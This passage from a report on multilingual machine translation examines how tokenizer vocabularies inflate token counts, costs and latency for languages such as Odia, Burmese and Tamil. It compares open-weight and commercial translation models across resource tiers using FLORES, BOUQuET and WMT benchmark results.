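Qwen3.8 has the largest vocabulary of the three, with 248,000 tokens, and MiniCPM5 the smallest, with 131,000.

The sentence "The clinic opens at nine" takes about 5 tokens, one for each word. The Sinhala translation, සායනය නවයට විවෘත වේ, takes up 51 bytes, with three bytes for each of its 16 characters (counting vowel signs) and one for each of its three spaces. Since 99.4% of MiniCPM5's Sinhala tokens are single bytes, the translation takes about 51 tokens, ten times as many as the English.

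A larger vocabulary can nearly remove the difference in token count between Marathi and English on a simple sentence. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer needs 6 tokens for the Marathi मी आज बाजारात जात आहे, "I am going to the market today". On full FLORES sentences, however, Marathi still takes 82% more tokens than English.

### Length ratios

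The usual way to compare languages is the length ratio:

$$\text{length ratio}=\frac{\text{tokens in language } X}{\text{tokens in the same sentence in English}}$$

*Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Shang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) computed the ratios on 1,012 FLORES sentences in 46 languages. Qwen3 has the same ratios as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Seed-X and HY-MT1.5 are specialised translation models from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent.

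| Language | NLLB | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Seed-X | HY-MT1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Bengali | 1.28 | 1.21 | 5.03 | 4.43 | 5.72 |
| Hindi | 1.21 | 1.31 | 4.42 | 3.84 | 4.70 |
| Tamil | 1.42 | 1.47 | 6.11 | 4.99 | 7.54 |
| Khmer | 1.78 | 2.73 | 6.47 | 5.81 | 8.59 |
| Lao | 1.47 | 2.62 | 5.69 | 10.88 | 9.41 |
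| Burmese | 1.58 | 2.41 | 8.93 | 7.12 | 11.28 |
| Average of all languages | 1.24 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.54 | 2.91 |

An average English sentence takes about 27 tokens with both Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The Burmese version takes about 65 with Gemma 3 and 244 with Qwen3. Qwen has since enlarged its vocabulary from about 152,000 to 248,000 tokens, so the Qwen3 figures don't apply to Qwen3.5 or Qwen3.8.

*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) suggests that commercial providers have invested more in multilingual vocabularies than open-weight developers have. On a small set of programming lessons, it reports a Bengali ratio of 1.56 for GPT-4o and about 4.5 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B. But it covers only two open tokenizers, both old. On FLORES, Gemma 3's ratio is 1.21, lower than the 1.72 that Arimbur and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

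A low ratio is useful only if the tokenizer preserves the text. Some older tokenizers replace anything they can't encode with a single "unknown" marker. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) reports that mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google, needs only 1.10 tokens per Odia word because 88% of those tokens are unknown markers. Unknown markers probably also explain Churchill and Skiena's finding that Google's T5 encodes Chinese with less than a third of the tokens it needs for English. They attribute this to Chinese characters in T5's vocabulary, but they count only 10 three-byte characters there, and practically all Chinese characters take three bytes.

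Factors other than the alphabet also raise the ratio. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) compared translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that GPT-4o's tokenizer gave Yoruba a ratio of 3.1 and Bengali 1.7, although Yoruba uses Latin letters. Yoruba's accents and dots are a likely reason, since many accented forms are rare in web text.

The way a text stores its accents can also affect this ratio. Câmara's ratio for Vietnamese is 3.6 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, whereas Churchill and Skiena measured 1.5 on FLORES. Unicode allows an accented letter to be one character or a letter followed by separate marks, and Câmara's text probably uses the second form. Qwen2.5's tokenizer, which joins the marks to their letters before splitting the text, gives the expected 1.5.

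A small share of the tokenizer's training sample only partly explains why some languages need more tokens. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) compared tokenizers that were each trained on a single language, with equal amounts of text and equal vocabulary sizes. Token counts still varied widely between languages.

### Token activation rate

In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) make the most direct attempt to connect tokenizers with translation quality. They tested 15 systems on 22 language pairs, ten of which did not include English, with 3,000 sentences per pair. They prompted the language models without examples and with five, and scored the output mainly with COMET-22 and BLEU. The COMET scores below come from the runs without examples.

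They also defined a token activation rate (TAR). For a model *M* with vocabulary *V* and a sample of text *D* in language *l*,

$$\text{TAR}(l,M)=\frac{|\{t\in V_M : t\in \text{Tokenize}_M(D_l)\}|}{|V_M|}$$

The rate is the number of different tokens that occur in the text divided by the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. For example, 3,000 Arabic sentences use 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in Qwen3-4B's vocabulary, a rate of 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew have low rates with nearly every model. For a language pair, Qian and Scherrer add the rates of the two languages.

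The second column of this table shows the correlation between that sum and COMET across the 22 pairs. The others show average COMET scores.

| Model | Correlation of TAR with COMET | Pairs without English | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.691 | 0.752 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.67 | 0.752 | 0.797 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.66 | 0.756 | 0.808 | 0.820 |
| Tower+ 72B | 0.60 | 0.784 | 0.846 | 0.831 |
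| NLLB 3.3B | 0.56 | 0.767 | 0.858 | 0.817 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.55 | 0.783 | 0.881 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.54 | 0.774 | 0.870 | 0.841 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | 0.781 | 0.890 | 0.845 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 0.32 | 0.785 | 0.890 | 0.847 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant except DeepSeek's. Every model scores lower on the pairs without English, but the choice of test sets exaggerates the gap. Six of the ten pairs without English come from subtitles of TED talks. Gemma 3 averages 0.73 on those six and 0.86 on the other four, slightly above its average for translation into English. Speakers give most TED talks in English and volunteers translate the subtitles, so the Arabic and Hebrew versions of a line are usually separate translations of the English. This can lower the score of a faithful translation, as it probably did for BLOOM from Spanish to French.

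Shang and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they used the same FLORES sentences for every language pair. Gemma 3 12B's average COMET score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 88.7 when translating from English and 86.0 from Chinese. The drop from leaving out English is therefore closer to 3 points than to 11.

### Does the vocabulary cause the poor translations?

Qian and Scherrer treat TAR as a sign of how well a language is represented in a model's training text. Calculating it takes only a tokenizer and some sentences, with no generated text or model weights, although they describe it as capturing how a model uses its tokens during generation. Two models with the same vocabulary therefore get the same rate, however well each translates. Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B share a tokenizer, but their scores for translating English to Tamil are 0.67 and 0.86, respectively.

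Qian and Scherrer checked the link with training text in BLOOMZ and EuroLLM, two models whose developers published the language shares. The rank correlation between a language's share and its TAR was 0.77 for BLOOMZ and 0.67 for EuroLLM. This is reasonable support for the link, but it comes from only ten languages per model, and there are clear exceptions. In BLOOMZ, Gujarati has a higher TAR than Tamil (2.30% against 1.73%), although the training text contained seven times as much Tamil.

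Developers usually learn the vocabulary from text similar to the pretraining text. A language with little text gets both few tokens in the vocabulary and little training, so a correlation can't show which of the two hurts translation. Having few tokens could plausibly hurt it, because a word with its own token has its own vector, which training can fit to the word's meaning. When a word is split into bytes, the model has to assemble it from vectors that it also uses for other words and scripts.

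*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on exam questions in 16 African languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy fell as tokens per word rose, though only 12 of these results were significant after correction for multiple tests. The study has the same weakness, since the languages with the most tokens per word also tend to have the least text, which could itself lower accuracy.

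Comparing models that share a tokenizer but differ in training helps separate the effects of the two. Qwen3 kept Qwen2.5's vocabulary, but its 14-billion-parameter version scored 85.5 on COMET, up from 79.0, when translating from English into the languages in Shang and colleagues' study. HY-MT1.5 has the worst average length ratio in their table, but its 7-billion-parameter version scores 87.5 across 31 languages. A poor vocabulary evidently doesn't prevent good translation if the model gets enough training. Finding out whether a better vocabulary would have improved these models further would require training the same model on the same text with two different tokenizers.

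Qian and Scherrer also looked at reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models wrote more reasoning tokens when the target language had a low TAR, although the correlation was weak (−0.26). The extra reasoning helped some models. For Qwen3 4B, the language pairs with the most reasoning tokens improved the most over the version without reasoning, and the English-to-Tamil score rose from 0.67 to 0.78.

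For DeepSeek-V3.2, the correlation with the change in COMET was strongly negative (−0.98), but nearly all of that seems to come from one pair, Arabic to Hebrew, where reasoning lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.67. No other pair changed by more than about 0.01. For K2-Think-V2 and Olmo-3-7B-Think, the correlation was close to zero. Reasoning therefore adds tokens in the languages that already need the most, without reliably improving quality.

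### What the extra tokens cost

Arimbur and colleagues trace research on this problem to two studies from 2023. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues showed in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* that users paid more for languages that needed more tokens, because companies charge by the token.

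Newer tokenizers have reduced the difference for only some languages. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the ratio on FLORES fell from 4.8 to 1.6 for Hindi and from 12.5 to 5.0 for Odia. For Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, it rose from 12.8 to 13.7.

Suppose a health ministry wants to translate a million English sentences of FLORES length, about 26 tokens each, with DeepSeek's cheaper "flash" model. Arimbur and colleagues list its peak price on 5 November 2026 as $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. With a length ratio of *r*, and leaving out the instructions in the prompt, the cost in dollars is

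$$\text{from English: } 26\,(0.30+1.20\,r)\qquad \text{into English: } 26\,(0.30\,r+1.20)$$

Their ratios for DeepSeek's tokenizer give these amounts:

| Language | Length ratio | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length as English | 1.00 | $39 | $39 |
| Bengali | 2.03 | $71 | $47 |
| Hindi | 2.81 | $95 | $53 |
| Tamil | 3.07 | $104 | $55 |
| Odia | 5.58 | $182 | $75 |
| Santali | 6.44 | $209 | $81 |

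Translating into the smaller language costs more than translating out of it because output tokens are four times as expensive as input tokens. Models also tend to do worse in that direction.

These are small sums for a ministry, and the choice of model can matter more than the ratio. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 conversations in Odia would cost about 284,000 rupees a month with GPT-4o, 38,000 with DeepSeek's flash model and 5,100 with Sarvam 105B, an Indian open-weight model whose tokenizer has a ratio of only 1.43 for Odia. They assumed the length of the conversations and didn't compare the quality of the answers. They also work for a company with a competing tokenizer, which they didn't test in this study.

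Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't pay per token but waits longer for text that needs more tokens. A model generates one token at a time, so at 50 tokens per second the average English sentence takes about half a second and its Odia translation about three seconds. The extra tokens also fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. At Odia's length ratio, a window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much text as about 23,000 tokens would hold in English, which limits how much of a long document the model can consider when it translates the next sentence.

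If AI prices keep falling fast, the higher price of a one-off Odia translation will matter only briefly. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI Is Getting Cheaper Faster than Any Other Transformative Technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the Odia translation would cost $14 next year instead of $182. With a ratio of 5.58, Odia speakers would pay what English speakers pay today after log 5.58 / log 13 years, or about eight months. This also weakens the idea that token prices alone decide who can afford to use AI.

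It is less convincing for other uses. At any given time, a budget still buys less than a fifth as much Odia text as English, and cheaper tokens don't enlarge the context window. Part of the fall in cost comes from small models catching up with large ones on benchmarks, and small models tend to lose more quality in low-resource languages, as BLOOM did in Hindi. The cost of a good Odia translation may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of a good score on an English test.

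The ratio changes only when a developer changes the vocabulary, which can take years. Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V4 models split ordinary text into the same tokens as V3. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) presents a vocabulary that uses fewer tokens than GPT-4o's in 172 of the 204 languages tested. But a finished model can't simply switch to a new vocabulary, because the model's weights depend on the old tokens. Developers must either train a new model or extend the existing vocabulary.

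## The gap in the open models of 2025 and 2026

Open-weight models now translate far better than Llama 2 did. The best of them come close to the leading commercial systems when translating between English and a few dozen widely spoken languages. They are still weak in most other languages, especially when translating into them.

### From 2023 to early 2025

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, compared eight language models on 102 FLORES languages, including the open-weight Llama 2 and the closed GPT-4. They put eight example translations in each prompt and scored 100 sentences per translation direction. One of their baselines was a small version of NLLB-200 with 1.3 billion parameters. These are average BLEU scores for five of their language groups, first into English and then from English:

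| Language group | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | NLLB 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance (8 languages) | 41.1 / 27.8 | 47.3 / 44.5 | 46.3 / 43.5 |
| Slavic (12) | 34.0 / 20.2 | 41.2 / 36.1 | 39.2 / 36.6 |
| Indo-Aryan (10) | 6.7 / 1.6 | 37.3 / 21.4 | 40.8 / 34.0 |
| Dravidian (4) | 2.7 / 0.6 | 33.1 / 18.6 | 39.1 / 37.3 |
| Atlantic–Congo (14) | 8.8 / 2.5 | 28.3 / 13.7 | 32.2 / 22.0 |

Llama 2 could translate from Romance and Slavic languages reasonably well, but it was useless for the languages of India and most of sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4 did much better, but it translated into these languages less well than from them. BLEU scores for different target languages aren't comparable, so it is fairest to compare GPT-4 with NLLB in the same direction. GPT-4 reached 92% of NLLB's score when translating Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi and Bengali into English, and 63% when translating from English into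 them. For Dravidian languages such as Tamil and Telugu, the figures were 85% and 50%.

GPT-4 beat NLLB in 41% of the directions to or from English, and Google Translate led both in most language groups.

By early 2025, open models had caught up with much of this. *Multilingual Machine Translation with Open Large Language Models at Practical Scale* (Cui, Gao et al., 2025) tested six open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 28 widely spoken languages. The best, Google's Gemma 2 9B, averaged 84.7 out of 100 on COMET when translating from English. That was ahead of the closed GPT-3.5 at 82.5, but behind the largest NLLB model (54.5 billion parameters) at 87.1 and Google Translate at 88.5.

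The six open models differed more when translating from English than when translating into it. Mistral 7B, the weakest, trailed Gemma 2 by 12 points from English and by 7 points into English.

### Scores by resource level

The broadest comparison of open models is the one that Alastruey and colleagues published in March 2026 with Meta's translation models for 1,600 languages. They tested the models on BOUQuET and grouped the results by resource tier. OMT-LLaMA is Meta's own specialised model, which the team made by training Llama 3 further on text in many more languages. The other open-weight models in this table are Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama 3, the specialised Tower+ and the smaller NLLB-200 that most people use. The scores are ChrF++:

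| Model | Into English: high | Mid | Low | Extremely low | From English: high | Mid | Low | Extremely low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.3 | 51.3 | 34.8 | 27.4 | 62.6 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6 | 49.9 | 33.6 | 25.4 | 63.6 | 43.7 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.0 | 47.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 60.2 | ≈37 | 23.7 | 16.2 |
| Tower+ 72B | 66.5 | 43.3 | 31.7 | 25.2 | 58.9 | 26.9 | 15.2 | 11.3 |
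| NLLB-200 3B | 61.5 | 52.4 | 32.1 | 25.5 | 62.9 | 46.8 | 24.6 | 17.5 |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 65.1 | 53.5 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 60.7 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 |

(The ≈37 for Llama 3 is an estimate from its average over all tiers.)

In the high tier, all six models score similarly, between 61 and 67 when translating into English and between 58 and 64 when translating from it, although the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest.

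Scores fall steeply from there. BOUQuET contains the same sentences in every language, so translations into English all have the same references. Gemma 3's drop from 65.3 to 27.4 when translating into English therefore reflects a real loss of understanding, not an effect of the metric. Its score for translating from English drops further, from 62.6 to 14.8, but some of that drop may come from differences between the target languages, such as typical word length.

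A ChrF++ score of 15 is barely better than no translation, since the clinic sentence left in English scored 10.4 against its Swahili reference. The zero tier gives a better estimate of the floor, with the six models scoring between 10.3 and 14.3 from English and between 21.6 and 24.6 into English. The narrow spread suggests that none of them can do much with these languages. Even OMT-LLaMA has no advantage, scoring three points below Gemma 3 into English. Gemma 3's score of 27.4 for the extremely low tier is therefore only slightly better than guessing in fluent English.

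The choice of model matters most for mid-tier languages. NLLB-200 is the oldest and smallest model in the table, but it beats GPT-OSS by 3 points, Gemma 3 by 6 and Tower+ by 20 when translating from English into these languages. It leads Gemma 3 by only 1 point when translating into English. Alastruey and colleagues see NLLB's strong ranking from English as a sign that developers of newer models still invest too little in generating text in diverse languages, a criticism they extend to their own models.

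Tower+, a specialised model, covers only 22 languages. It has the best score of any model from high-tier languages into English, but from English into the mid tier it scores about 10 points or more below every other model in the table.

In the low tier, GPT-OSS scores higher than NLLB, and Gemma 3 nearly matches NLLB. This comparison is a little unfair to NLLB because BOUQuET includes languages outside NLLB's fixed list. On FLORES+, whose languages largely match that list, NLLB scores 32.5 from English into the extremely low tier, ahead of GPT-OSS at 29.2 and Gemma 3 at 26.4.

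Scores for the smallest languages are also much higher on FLORES+. Gemma 3 scores 48.1 on FLORES+ when translating from the extremely low tier into English, against 27.4 on BOUQuET. Much of the difference is probably because the two sets contain different languages. The NLLB project chose its 200 languages partly because they had enough material to work with. Models may also have seen the FLORES sentences in training. A developer who reports only FLORES scores will make a model look much better at understanding very small languages than it is.

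### Why reading is easier than writing

*Are Small Language Models the Silver Bullet to Low-Resource Languages Machine Translation?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the Luxembourgish sentence *Wéi vill Sprooche schwätzt Dir?* ("How many languages do you speak?"). A model trained on a great deal of German and very little Luxembourgish can probably work out the meaning, because *vill* looks like German *viele*, *Sprooche* like *Sprachen*, and *schwätzt* belongs to a verb that means "chat" in German. If one word stays unclear, the others narrow down its meaning. The model then writes its translation in English, the language it handles best.

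To translate the English sentence into Luxembourgish, the model has to produce *Sprooche* rather than *Sprachen* and *schwätzt* rather than a form of *sprechen*. It has to know the one accepted spelling of each word, because the prompt doesn't contain it. German words are always likely alternatives, since the model has seen them far more often, and each one it writes makes another more likely. The result may be a mixture of the two languages or plain German.

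Luxembourgish scores fit this account. When Song and colleagues had a GPT-4o model translate Luxembourgish news and dictionary sentences into English, human checkers marked 92% of a sample as fully correct. Before further training, two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, scored around 30 BLEU from English into Luxembourgish and above 40 in the other direction. BLEU isn't strictly comparable between the two directions, but the difference would not surprise someone who reads both languages.

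Human scores avoid that problem, because a judge can use the same scale for any language. Alastruey and colleagues asked people to rate translations from 1 to 5 in 57 directions, covering 80 language varieties. A score above 2.5 means roughly that a system conveys the core meaning in most cases, and the team describes 4 as really good. The judges rated OMT-LLaMA and the rival that had done best on automatic scores. "High" here combines the high and mid tiers, and "low" combines the low and extremely low tiers:

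| Direction | Number of directions | OMT-LLaMA | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| High to high | 16 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| High to low | 18 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| Low to high | 15 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Low to low | 8 | 2.96 | 2.66 |
| All | 57 | 3.38 | 2.67 |

The rivals' translations from low-resource languages into larger ones generally conveyed the gist (2.69), but their translations into low-resource languages were mostly useless (1.61). That difference was about 1.1 points for the rivals and 0.3 for OMT-LLaMA. OMT-LLaMA scored higher than its rival in 44 of the 57 directions and never trailed by more than 0.3 points. Some of the largest gains were from Indonesian into Batak Angkola, a language of Sumatra, and between French and Wolof in both directions.

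The row for translation between two low-resource languages doesn't fit the pattern. If the only difficulty were writing in a low-resource language, the rivals should have done as badly there as in the high-to-low directions, but they scored higher, at 2.66. That average covers only eight directions, so it depends heavily on which pairs the team chose, and a few pairs of closely related languages could have raised it. The human results are still the best evidence of the asymmetry, but they don't measure its size precisely.

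Both systems received mostly the lowest possible scores when translating from Hausa into Central Kanuri written in Arabic script, from Spanish into Tzotzil (a Mayan language of Mexico), and from Purepecha, another language of Mexico, into Spanish. The Purepecha result is a failure to understand the source language, so transfer from other languages doesn't always help a model read. Purepecha has no known relatives, which leaves a model little to transfer from.

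### Up to 1,560 languages

For most languages, translation can be tested only on the Bible. Alastruey and colleagues tested it on the Gospel of John, in both directions between English and 1,560 languages.

To count how many languages a model understands, they first converted automatic scores into estimates of human ones. They took translations into English that people had already rated and fitted a curve from MetricX, a neural metric from Google, to the ratings. They then applied the curve to the Bible translations. With a threshold of 2.5 for "passable" and 3.5 for "good", these are the numbers of languages that each model understood:

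| Model | Passable or better | Good |
|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 440 | about 130 |
| OMT-NLLB 3B | 416 | about 130 |
| NLLB-200 | 221 | about 130 |

OMT-NLLB, a second new model from the same project, has an encoder and a decoder like the original NLLB. The new models doubled the number of languages that a system can roughly understand, but the number it understands well has stayed at about 130 since 2022, or 8% of the languages in the test.

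With OMT-LLaMA, 1,120 of the 1,560 languages fall short of "passable" even on biblical text, though the team had trained on other books of the Bible. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's summary that the new models are close to solving the understanding part of the problem for the 1,600 languages. A later passage is more accurate and describes translation for small languages as still far from solved.

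For translation from English into the same languages, the team ranked the target languages by score for each model. Every rival system's output was no better than random after the first 300 to 400 languages, while OMT-LLaMA's reached that point at around 1,200.

OMT-LLaMA is counted as writing 1,200 languages but understanding only 440 because the standard for writing is much lower. Translations into a language only have to beat random text, which a few correct words can achieve. Translations out of a language have to be passable, which means they carry the main meaning. No automatic metric in the study can measure whether sentences in such small languages are grammatical or natural, so Alastruey and colleagues don't claim that the model's translations into any particular number of them are good enough to use.

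OMT-LLaMA's lead on this test also comes partly from its training data. For most of these languages, the team's main source of sentence pairs was Bible translations, which came to around 600 million sentences in total. A model that learned a language mainly from Bible text will do well on more Bible text, but may not have learned the word for "clinic". The human ratings are reassuring because they come from BOUQuET, which isn't biblical, but they cover only 80 of the language varieties.

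The comparison may understate the rivals' ability for two other reasons. The team didn't check thoroughly that each model had correctly identified the 1,560 target languages, and its short prompt without examples may have held the rivals back, as an unsuitable prompt did with PaLM. A better prompt, though, could not have supplied vocabulary that a model had never learned.

### Translation without English

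Many speakers of small languages need to translate to and from a language other than English. A clinic in the Guatemalan highlands would more likely need K'iche' and Spanish. Alastruey and colleagues therefore paired each BOUQuET language with at least one larger language from the same country or region, for 514 directions in total. Spanish, for example, served as the partner for Catalan, Basque and many indigenous languages of the Americas. The table compares average ChrF++ scores with English and with these partner languages:

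| Model | From English | From a partner language | Into English | Into a partner language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 32.8 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.8 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 33.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.9 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 33.7 |
| NLLB-200 3B | 31.3 | 27.5 | 37.9 | 32.0 |

Replacing English as the source lowered scores by 2 to 4 points. On the team's own metric, BLASER 3, however, OMT-LLaMA scored 0.32 in both cases, and Gemma 3 rose from 0.26 to 0.27. The language the model has to write therefore limits these translations, and a Spanish document is about as good a starting point as an English one.

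Translation into a partner language seems to be worse than into English, but the two right-hand columns have different target languages, so their ChrF++ scores aren't directly comparable. BLASER 3 also fell, from 0.44 to 0.37 for Gemma 3. This makes sense, because a model trained mostly on English writes English best. But OMT-LLaMA translated Aguaruna, a language of Peru, better into Spanish than into English, and Baatonum, a language of Benin and Nigeria, better into French. The team suggests that these pairs may have more training data, or that the metrics may be more lenient in languages other than English.

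Zhu and colleagues had found a larger penalty with GPT-4 for translating from languages other than English. Its average BLEU score into Atlantic–Congo languages was 13.7 from English, 10.4 from French and 7.6 from Chinese. Some of that penalty probably came from FLORES, whose references follow the English wording. BOUQuET is a fairer test of how the source language affects translation.

### What small models lose

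A model with a few billion parameters can run on an ordinary computer, so it is the most likely choice for an organisation with little money. Song and colleagues tested how well such models understand low-resource languages. They used eight open-weight models from 2024, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, to translate from about 200 FLORES languages into English. They then had a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, grade each translation from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.8 or more as good.

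The small models' scores dropped much further than the larger models' in the low-resource languages of each family, such as Sinhala (Indo-Aryan), Luxembourgish (Germanic) and Silesian (Slavic). Scores were lowest in Niger–Congo, Austronesian and the smaller Afro-Asiatic languages. The grader, Gemma 3, is a language model, and the team warns that its scores can't guarantee accuracy. But it is a more reasonable choice here than it would be for translations into Sinhala, because all the translations were into English, which it handles well.

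The BOUQuET results extend this finding to the direction that Song and colleagues left out of their large test. Three model families in Meta's comparison came in more than one size:

| Model | High to English | Low to English | English to high | English to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 65.0 | 33.3 | 60.2 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0 | 27.5 | 52.7 | 13.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6 | 33.6 | 63.6 | 26.0 |
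| GPT-OSS 20B | 62.5 | 30.7 | 59.2 | 20.2 |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 65.1 | 38.7 | 60.7 | 30.8 |
| OMT-LLaMA 1B | 63.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 | 25.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scores 6% lower than the 70-billion version when translating from high-tier languages into English, but 45% lower from English into low-tier languages, where its score of 13.1 is near the bottom of the scale. Bawden and Yvon found the same pattern in BLOOM, whose smaller versions lost proportionally more in Hindi than in French.

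However, OMT-LLaMA's 1-billion-parameter version scored higher than Llama 3 70B in both low-tier columns. Specialised training on the right languages can therefore make up for a seventyfold difference in size, at least for translation. Where a small model adapted to a language exists, it is a much better choice than a large one without that adaptation.

### Open models against commercial ones

On widely spoken languages the picture is very different. Shang and colleagues, a team from Xiaomi and Xiamen University, compared open and closed systems in 46 of them, from French and Hindi to Khmer and Lao. They gave the general-purpose open models eight example translations. The table shows average BLEU and COMET scores on FLORES+, and scores on WMT24++, a newer test set, from XCOMET, which needs no reference translation:

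| System | From English: BLEU / COMET | Into English: BLEU / COMET | WMT24++ from English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate (closed) | 42.9 / 89.9 | 47.4 / 89.4 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 42.4 / 90.4 | 46.4 / 89.4 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 38.4 / 89.9 | 43.6 / 89.2 | 84.9 |
| MiLMMT-46 12B | 41.2 / 90.2 | 45.5 / 89.2 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.3 / 88.7 | 44.3 / 88.7 | 78.0 |
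| NLLB 54.5B | 38.1 / 87.9 | 43.2 / 88.1 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.7 / 86.2 | 43.1 / 88.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.2 / 85.5 | 42.1 / 88.2 | 70.6 |

Gemma 3 slightly outperforms the largest NLLB model, while Gemma 2 trailed that model when translating from English. MiLMMT-46, a version of Gemma 3 trained further for translation, scores about the same as Google Translate and Gemini 3 Pro on the neural metrics. For these languages, a model that anyone can download and run on a single good graphics card matches services that were among the best available in early 2026.

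Whether MiLMMT-46 equals those services depends on the metric. Google Translate has the higher BLEU score on FLORES+ in both directions. The XCOMET result is also not fully independent of the model's training. To build the last stage of the training data, the team had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 write several translations of each sentence and kept the one that scored best on XCOMET and a related metric, COMETKiwi. The team then evaluated the model on WMT24++ with the same two metrics. A model trained on translations chosen for their high XCOMET scores will score well on XCOMET, whether or not readers prefer those translations. The untuned Gemma 3 does not have this problem, and on FLORES+ it comes within about a point of Google Translate on COMET.

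The gap between open and closed models is again wider for translation from English than into English. Qwen3 trails Gemini 3 Pro by 4.8 COMET points from English and 1.2 points into English.

These results agree with Meta's where the two studies' languages overlap. Shang and colleagues, who found that Gemma 3 rivals Google Translate, chose widely spoken languages, most of which probably belong to the high tier or the better-supported part of the mid tier. In the high tier, Alastruey and colleagues also found Gemma 3 level with NLLB when translating from English and ahead of it when translating into English. They found that Gemma 3 conveyed almost nothing in the extremely low tier, but about two thirds of the 275 language varieties in BOUQuET have fewer than 1 million sentence pairs, and Shang and colleagues tested few if any of those.

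Differences in method push the results in the same direction. The Xiaomi team's prompts included example translations, which show a model the format and the target language, but Meta's did not. The average over 46 languages can also hide weak ones, since a poor score in Lao barely changes it.

A claim that an open model "matches Google Translate" therefore applies to a specific list of languages, and a buyer needs to know whether a particular language is on it. Even a strong average is almost no evidence of how well the model translates a language that isn't on the list.

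### Models released since mid-2026

Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, published a comparison in September 2026 that covers newer models. North Small Translate is an open-weight translation model from the Canadian company Cohere. The company entered it in the 2026 competition of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. One column of the table below gives scores on the competition's texts from GEMBA, a method in which a large language model grades each translation out of 100. The other gives scores on WMT24++ from a version of xCOMET:

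| System | GEMBA, WMT 2026 | xCOMET, WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 81.6 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| DeepL (closed) | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 72.3 | 76.6 |
| Google Translate (closed) | 68.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 61.9 | – |

The scores confirm that open models are competitive with commercial services on the languages that companies usually support, but they don't rank the systems reliably. Google Translate is second from last on GEMBA but second on xCOMET. One likely reason is that the 2026 competition added instructions on how to translate each text, which a conventional translation service can't follow. Cohere also used a language model as a judge when it trained North Small Translate, so the model was trained to score well with graders of this kind. The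 paper discloses that Kocmi, its lead author, helps organise the competition.

After a training stage in which the model learned from a language model's grades, its translations got worse in a few low-resource languages. Kocmi and colleagues blame the grading model's weakness in those languages, and they had to repair the damage with another round of training. GEMBA scores also come from a language model, so they deserve less trust for a low-resource language than for German, just as the translations do, because language models are weaker in low-resource languages.

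Averages like these can't show how the newest models perform by resource level, and the choice of languages limits them further. North Small Translate supports 50 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. It covers Maltese, Icelandic and Irish but no sub-Saharan African language, not even Swahili or Hausa, which each have tens of millions of speakers.

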